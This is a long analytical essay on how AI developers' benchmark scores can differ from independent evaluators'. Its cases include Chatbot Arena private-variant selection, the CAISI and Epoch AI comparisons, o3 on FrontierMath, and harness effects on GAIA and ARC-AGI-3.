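To judge an omission, a reader would need to know which tasks were dropped, why each one was dropped, and whether the decision came before or after the first run. The reader would also need to know whether every model in the chart had the same tasks removed. If the developer's model skips 23 tasks and its rival's copied score covers all 500, the comparison is flawed, and a reader can't tell that from the scores alone. Results from other models can help show whether the omitted tasks were solvable. At least one earlier run on the public leaderboard had solved 11 of Epoch AI's 16 omitted tasks, so they were not all impossible. Outsiders could check OpenAI's 23 the same way if they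 had the task names.

The harness and the token budget may affect scores more than a handful of tasks does. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets.

### Choosing the model after the test

Even when an outsider runs the test, a developer can select results if it decides which ones become public. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, members of the public type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. The developer controls neither the questions nor the judges, so few popular tests are less like a self-run evaluation.

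Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and published only the score of the version they preferred. By collecting random battles between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

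Researchers tested the effect of entering several variants of a model with real submissions to the Arena leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that submits several variants and keeps the best score exploits that noise.

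The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but their text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best-of-*k* formula gives an estimate between these. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If Meta's 27 variants were equally good and had similar margins, the best variant's score would have been about 21 points too high. On a chess-style scale, a 21-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, which is a small difference in quality but enough to pass several models where scores are close.

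Arena also pointed out that the inflation from luck shrinks after release, because voting continues and the new votes played no part in choosing the winner. If a variant wins on 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, roughly half of the inflation remains. Continued voting is a safeguard that a fixed benchmark run on the developer's own machines lacks, but it doesn't help readers who see the score on launch day. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

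Variants also differ in quality, so a company with 27 tries can overtake one that has slightly better models but only a single try. Arena argued that helping developers find their best variant is a good thing, and it is for users of that model. Arena also said that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues called the practice undisclosed and wanted every score published permanently, including those of private variants. They acknowledge that most of the lead authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena also has an interest in defending its product.

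Private testing also helps developers because each variant collects real users' requests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

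In Meta's case, the tested model and the released one also differed. In April 2025, a Llama 4 model called Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, and users who tried it were puzzled that it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason is that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one users could get. Arena first responded to the Singh paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, but Maverick's score came from a different version. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the response also missed the main point, since a company can still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

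Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). Every score in such a chart could be accurate for some version of Llama 4, even though no single version achieved them all.

### Counting the tries without seeing the scores

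Outsiders rarely learn even how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because each one took part in public battles. They couldn't see the variants' final scores, so they couldn't work out how many points Meta gained by choosing among them.

Ordinary launch documents reveal less about how results were selected. A team that tried one prompt and a team that tried twenty and kept the best result can publish the same score with the same footnote. If a benchmark is missing from a launch post, readers can't tell whether the developer dropped it because every model now scores near 100% or because its own model did badly. Surveys of these documents can identify where selection could have happened, but estimating its size requires the missing scores or an independent run of the same test.

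## Developers' scores set beside outsiders' scores

When an outsider runs a benchmark that a developer has already reported, anyone can work out the same-test gap by subtraction. Epoch AI did so for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that call for graduate-level knowledge. For each of eight developers, it took the best model among those it had tested itself. Seven of the developers had published a score of their own:

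| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed, which was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's own. None of the eight gaps between the reported scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

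This is good evidence that developers don't routinely add ten points to their scores. Even for Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena entry differed from the released model, the two scores are within three points of each other. But the comparison could easily miss smaller gaps, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a single gap has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. If a developer tried five equally good prompts and published the best result, this would add about 2.4 points on a test of 198 questions, assuming the run-to-run noise of the imaginary model from the earlier sections. Epoch AI's test would usually miss an increase of that size.

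Pooling the seven developer-reported scores gives a more precise test. The mean gap is +1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so the pooled *z* is about 1.1 and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +3.1. Six of the seven gaps are positive. If only chance separated the scores, six or more would be positive one time in sixteen. The data are therefore compatible with no inflation and with average inflation of about three points.

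Even the pooled figure is rough, because Epoch AI's standard errors don't quite fit this comparison. They include variation from which questions were sampled, which cancels out of the gap when both sides use the same questions. Removing that variation would make a gap of 1.1 points harder to attribute to chance. But Epoch AI's method also treats each developer's score as if it had no noise, which makes the gaps look more significant than they are. Correcting both problems would require knowing how many runs are behind each published score.

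CAISI, a second outside evaluator, listed GPQA scores of 86.9% for GPT-5 and 72.6% for DeepSeek R1 in its December 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Both are about a point above the developers' own scores, so the small positive gaps in Epoch AI's table may be partly due to how Epoch AI ran the test.

GPQA also leaves a developer little to adjust, because the model reads a question and picks an answer. Coding tests leave more to adjust. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of small language models, checks 18 published scores for rival models by rerunning each test with one fixed setup. The median difference, ignoring direction, was about two points. On MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), no difference exceeded 2.3 points. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, all four rivals scored below their published figures, and Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to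 44.5%. The researchers attributed that drop to differences in how the scripts generate the code and clean it up afterwards. They were also competitors, so they stood to benefit from low scores for the rivals.

### Benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they don't

Scores that hold up one by one can still mislead if the developer has picked the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this test-choice gap by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is

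score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They then estimated each model's capability twice, once with nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported and once with ten that none of them had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two sets similar in difficulty. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. This gap equals two to three months of progress at the rates Ho and colleagues found, which were 0.55 units a year overall and 0.69 since early 2024. When they split the benchmarks at random instead, a gap this large appeared about 22% of the time on average, so the result is not statistically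 significant.

As with GPQA, the gap is small and in the direction that inflation would produce. However, the test counts a benchmark as reported for every model once any developer has published a score on it. If OpenAI drops a benchmark from a launch post because of a bad result, but Google has reported the same benchmark for its own model, OpenAI's bad result still goes into the "reported" set. So although the method can detect a general habit of training towards popular benchmarks, it can hardly detect a developer that leaves out its bad results one launch at a time. The variety of benchmarks in the 2025 announcements would make such omissions easy. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

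### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

CAISI found a much larger test-choice gap when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first checked its setup by reproducing the developer's GPQA score, getting 90% against the published 90.1%. CAISI's May 2026 report put the model about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, however, CAISI judged that the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

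The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company itself estimated from its reasoning results that it trailed the best models by about three to six months. Its table shows the model scoring 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 67.9% on a test of command-line work, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. The developer's estimate of the gap is therefore about three to six months, compared with the outsider's eight.

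To get from benchmark scores to months, CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which students answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an unknown ability θ_i, and each task *j* has an unknown difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Because the estimates account for difficulty, a model doesn't get a lower ability score just for being tested on harder tasks.

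CAISI then converts ability to a scale like chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have a 24% chance and GPT-5.5 an 82% chance. Finally, CAISI looks for the American model that had already reached DeepSeek's level, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier.

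A single ability number works well if models that are better at one kind of task are also better at the others, but DeepSeek's results are uneven. CAISI's table covers nine benchmarks, of which DeepSeek had reported two. On the other seven, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and lost on three:

| Benchmark DeepSeek had not reported | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
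| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

The model wins by 1 to 5 points and loses by 14 to 17, so most of its lag comes from three benchmarks in three domains, which together carry 60% of the weight. It does not lag behind Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics. CAISI also used the same statistical model to estimate the cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks.

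CAISI states that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. If it had selected them that way, the table above would be open to the same criticism as a developer's launch post. The evaluation gives no date for this commitment, and its chart comparing the two suites shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside those on which the model lags.

The two sides also differ on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% for its model and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI's scores on this test are usually lower than other evaluators', but the gap varies by model. For Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's report lists 80.8% and CAISI measured 79%. DeepSeek's model may need a larger budget than CAISI allowed, or the harness may suit it less. Some of the difference could also be noise, since CAISI's score for DeepSeek's model has a standard error of 2.8 points.

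### What a drop on a private test can show

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. An obvious explanation for the gap is contamination of the public test. On PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

But other models' scores also fall, including those of American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives both scores for more models, and the May evaluation supplies the figures for GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6:

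| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 34 |

GPT-5.4 mini scores a point below DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and drops just as far on PortBench, so if the drop proved that DeepSeek had trained on the public test, it would prove the same of OpenAI. Much of the drop is more simply explained by PortBench being harder and separating models more sharply. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are two points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 18 apart on PortBench, so models with nearly equal public scores can differ widely on the private test for reasons unrelated to where their developers are based.

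This doesn't rule out contamination, because all seven models could have seen the public tasks in training. If they did, every score in the middle column is too high. To separate the effect of memorization from that of difficulty, a tester would need new bug reports of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, and the attempts to rebuild ImageNet showed how hard it is to match difficulty.

A second case is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. CAISI disputed the comparison with Claude because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6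 on PortBench.

CAISI could have raised much of that objection without a private test. In its own runs on the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points, several times the standard error. The Claude comparison looks doubtful on a benchmark anyone can rerun, at least with CAISI's harness and budget. CAISI again reproduced individual scores, this time on GPQA and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. For both Chinese models, CAISI's results supported the developer's GPQA score but not its broader claim about where the model stood.

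### The outsider's interests and mistakes

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. The US Commerce Department spoke of ensuring "continued U.S. leadership in AI" when it published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the centre probably has a political agenda. The article also contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that shows a roughly constant gap. This disagreement is about the trend and doesn't settle whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in May.

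Political control could also affect which evaluations reach the public. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain press reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its model assessments. Khanna belongs to the opposition, and the letter relies on those press reports. If the reports are right, readers of CAISI's work, like readers of launch posts, see only the evaluations that someone approved for release.

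Outsiders can't inspect the tasks in PortBench or in OpenAI's Expert-SWE. In May, CAISI promised to describe PortBench in detail later. However, PortBench is only one of the three benchmarks behind most of DeepSeek's lag. Of the other two, CTF-Archive is public, so anyone with the equipment can run it. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are controlled by a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, which warns that a few third parties may have seen the semi-private set.

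CAISI's suite also changes between reports. Compared with the May table, the July results for GLM-5.2 add ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and omit ARC-AGI-2. Both changes may be justified, but a tester that revises its suite between reports regains some of the freedom it gave up by committing in advance.

However, several features of the May evaluation suggest that CAISI was not simply trying to make a Chinese model look bad. It ran the American models in the same harness as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It also published the mathematics results on which DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6. Readers who distrust CAISI can still use the results that favor DeepSeek, since they go against CAISI's presumed interest.

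Outside testers can also get a model's settings wrong by accident. For the mathematics benchmarks in the July evaluation, CAISI used Z.ai's published prompt, which instructs the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who overlooked that prompt would have found a sizeable gap between their scores and the developer's on the same test, and might have blamed the developer.

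### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. A gap like this can have many explanations. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, described the result as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely.

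Differences in the model and the test setup may explain some of the gap between the two scores. OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had shown in December, with less computing power for each problem and tuning for chat and other products. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists further possible causes: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness and more computing power, and the runs may have covered different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other.

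Differences in the model version and the computing it uses can be enough to produce a gap that large. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports results for two versions of o3 on the same hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The released version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. An outsider scored both versions, so self-testing can't explain the difference. Training may explain part of it, because OpenAI said the December version had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

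At its highest setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. The foundation kept the 82% off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. It also warned that the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be easier. If all the missing answers had been wrong, the score would have been 30%.

Access to tools can produce a gap as large as o3's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, DeepSeek's report lists Kimi K2.6 at 36.4% without tools and 54.0% with them. If a developer published one of these scores and an outsider published the other, the 18-point difference would come from tool access, even if both scores were accurate.

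OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the model and settings it used in December, but it was a poor guide to the product customers got four months later. Epoch AI's 10% could also be somewhat low for the released model. Epoch AI tested o3 before November 2025, when it raised its FrontierMath token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

FrontierMath itself also drew suspicion, because OpenAI had funded it and commissioned 300 of its problems. OpenAI has access to many of the problems, so critics could suspect it of training on them. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained its relationship with OpenAI clearly enough, even to contributors.

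Later results from Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, give a small test of that suspicion. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the held-back set. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 11% of those it had. Training on the answers would produce the opposite pattern. However, eight problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and GPT-5 Pro is a later model than o3.

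Both o3 scores also come from a faulty version of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 with *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the new Tier 4, which leaves little room for higher scores.

The scores a developer publishes can also change after they are posted, as happened with that announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to trace the numbers in OpenAI's post over about a day. On Tier 4, the score listed for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so these three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and the initial drop of nearly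 ten points was a difference of four problems.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, whose models each gained about two points on a healthcare benchmark. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Anyone calculating a same-test gap from such a post has to record which version of the post the developer's score came from.

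## Experiments that change the harness, the number of attempts or the grader

When a developer and an outsider publish different scores for the same model, their setups usually differ in several ways at once. An experimenter can separate the effects of these differences by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing one part of the setup at a time.

Four popular testing packages word the instructions for GPQA Diamond differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, on the test with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated a single setup, so there is no evidence from this experiment that any prompt was better than the others, but a developer with those results could still publish the 80%.

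### Changing the harness or the host

The harness matters much more when the model has to use tools. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest differences found, so a typical switch would change scores less. Still, a difference in harness could explain the gap of nearly seven points between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro on that benchmark, without any exaggeration by DeepSeek.

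Even the interface through which the harness sends requests to the model can change a score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated customer. Both companies would like outsiders to test their models in the most flattering way, but anyone with access to the two interfaces can check the figures.

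Epoch AI also tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the company that hosted them and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Amazon's service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts handled GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

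Epoch AI says in one passage that the harness influences scores the most, and in another that the host does. Both can be true if the first passage is about tests with tools and the second is about open-weight models. The host experiment somewhat overstates the host's effect, because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes scores.

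Nearly all of these hosting faults lower scores, so we should expect a small positive same-test gap for a new open-weight model even if its developer inflated nothing.

### A preregistered comparison of three harnesses

A preregistered experiment is one whose hypotheses and methods the researcher commits to, with a date, before collecting the data. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran one on harnesses. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) to five models in each of three harnesses:

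- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** the model plays three roles. One breaks the task into parts, another carries them out with tools, and another reviews the work and can ask for changes.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh and follows it.

Each model attempted every question three times in each harness. The table gives the difference in points between a model's best and worst harness. Many runs of the Claude models crashed for a technical reason, and the two Level 2 columns treat those runs differently.

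| Model | Level 1, crashed runs left out | Level 2, crashed runs counted as wrong | Level 2, crashed runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that at least one model would show a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1, and Haiku's gap was well above that. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. This was wrong at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap.

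The smallest gaps in the table are weak evidence that the harnesses differ. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so run-to-run noise would produce some gap even if the three harnesses were equally good. If the noise were the same as for the imaginary model in earlier sections, that gap would average about four points at Level 1 and three at Level 2. GPT-5.5's four-point gap at Level 1 is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

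Starace's headline gap of 28 points for Opus may also be too high. Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, which ended many runs in the two planning harnesses. ReAct used a different browsing tool and was largely unaffected. The gap is 28 points if the crashed runs would have gone as well as the others, and 14 if they would all have failed. Questions that require fetching web pages may be harder than average, which would put the true gap somewhere in between. Starace reports both figures in full, but had to choose which to emphasise after seeing them, because the preregistered plan could hardly have included a rule for a fault that turned up during the runs.

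The difference in browsing tools also makes it hard to say what caused the gap. Starace had planned to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct kept its default set, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The two planning harnesses multiplied Opus's odds of solving a question by similar amounts, 3.3 and 3.6. That is consistent with better tools causing much of the gain, though both harnesses also make the model plan before it acts. More compute doesn't explain the gain, because at Level 2 the models made an average of 22 tool calls in ReAct, 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in planner-then-executor.

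Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing those two is cleaner. Haiku solved only 23% of Level 1 questions in planner-then-executor, clearly fewer than in either of the other harnesses. Gemini, however, did best on Level 2 questions in that same harness. A developer can therefore have good reason to use a harness that unintentionally handicaps a rival's model.

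The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. In ReAct, GPT-5.5 solved about 76% of the Level 2 questions and Gemini about 69%. In planner-then-executor, Gemini led by 86% to 82%. Neither lead is conclusive on 86 questions, but two honest testers could have published opposite rankings. Starace also cites a broader study, by Ndzomga, that compared 33 harnesses across eight benchmarks. In that study, changing the harness made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable, so reversals may occur only between models with similar scores.

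### Second tries inside the harness

Starace used the three attempts per question only to average out noise. The script reran attempts that crashed, but never those that gave wrong answers. Rerunning wrong answers would have made the reported pass@1 closer to pass@*k*, because the answer key would have been used to choose which questions got another attempt.

A harness can also give a model second tries without the answer key. The rater in Planner-Actor-Rater can send work back, but has to judge it on its merits, as a user would. In Level 2 attempts where a tool call went wrong, the models still reached the right answer 57% of the time in Planner-Actor-Rater, 51% in planner-then-executor and 38% in ReAct. Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors, or that a written plan may remain usable after a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

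A customer who uses the same harness gets the same benefit from this kind of retry, so it isn't inflation. The score becomes misleading when a reader compares it with a rival's score from a harness that allowed no review, or expects the same score from a product that doesn't include the rater.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

The largest harness effect of 2026 came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation that gives a model simple turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

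ARC Prize originally tested every model in the same deliberately plain harness, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. The score puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had done well at other games, so they read through its attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

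OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it summarised old messages ("compaction") instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The higher score invites suspicion because OpenAI looked for a fault when the score was low, and companies seldom search their logs for errors that made a score too high. But rerunning only disappointing tests adds about a point by luck, as calculated earlier, and this score tripled. OpenAI also already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, and didn't find them by trying dozens of combinations on the games.

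According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that uniform settings keep comparisons between companies fair. The argument then moved to whether the plain harness was uniform, because it connected to models through an older style of interface that lacked some features.

In September, ARC Prize built a second harness, the "provider adapter", with the same two features, and tested OpenAI's next model in both. It used semi-private games, which it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores by reasoning effort:

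| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch post used the 99.9% figure, the best of six results, but this added less than two points to the six-result average of 98.3%. The choice of harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. It also changed the measured effect of extra reasoning on these games, which was very large and somewhat erratic in the standard harness but almost zero in the adapter.

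OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard harness. The results page does not name the harness behind each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says a result may come from either harness. The results page therefore appears to show a gain of 92 points in two months, from GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July to GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the gain in the standard harness was 55 points.

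The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake in its headline. OpenAI's new model was far better at ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.6 Sol in either harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two harness features in OpenAI's July experiment, so the harness can't produce a near-perfect score without a much better model. The comparison is loose because the July games were public and the September ones were not, but the choice of games is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference.

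### Fitted to the test or held back by it

When a model scores higher with a developer's custom harness than with a standard one, the developer may have fitted the custom harness to the test, so that the score won't carry over to other tasks. Or the standard harness may prevent the model from doing what it can do in ordinary use. We can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation is right.

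The ARC-AGI-3 evidence favours the second explanation. OpenAI identified the two settings on public games, and the settings then made an even bigger difference when ARC Prize tested them on unpublished games. Settings fitted to the quirks of the 25 public games would have helped much less on new ones. The later test isn't an exact replication because it used a different model, but the change of model makes it harder to argue that the settings suited only one.

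Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench page that model performance improved "significantly" after a major upgrade of its harness, software environments and token limits in February 2026. The models it retested had not changed, so its earlier scores for them were too low.

There is also evidence for fitting, though less of it. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly making adjustments that raise the benchmark score whether or not they help elsewhere. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry to its ARC-AGI-3 competition whose author found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. The entry scored highest on the leaderboard with all of its extra machinery switched off.

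None of these experiments isolates the effect of tuning a harness on the test tasks. Starace planned to submit results to GAIA's held-out test set, which would have helped, but did not do so. To measure the effect, an evaluator could split a benchmark randomly in half, tune the harness on one half, and score it on both halves before and after tuning. The gain on the other half would be real improvement, and any additional gain on the tuned half would be inflation.

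For the imaginary 500-task benchmark, each half would have 250 tasks and a run-to-run deviation of 1.8 points. Picking the best of twenty equally good prompts on one half would raise the score there by about 3.4 points but would not raise it on the other half. A developer that had kept its results for all twenty prompts could estimate this difference without running the model again, by repeatedly splitting the tasks at random, picking the prompt that scored best on one half, and looking up its score on the other.

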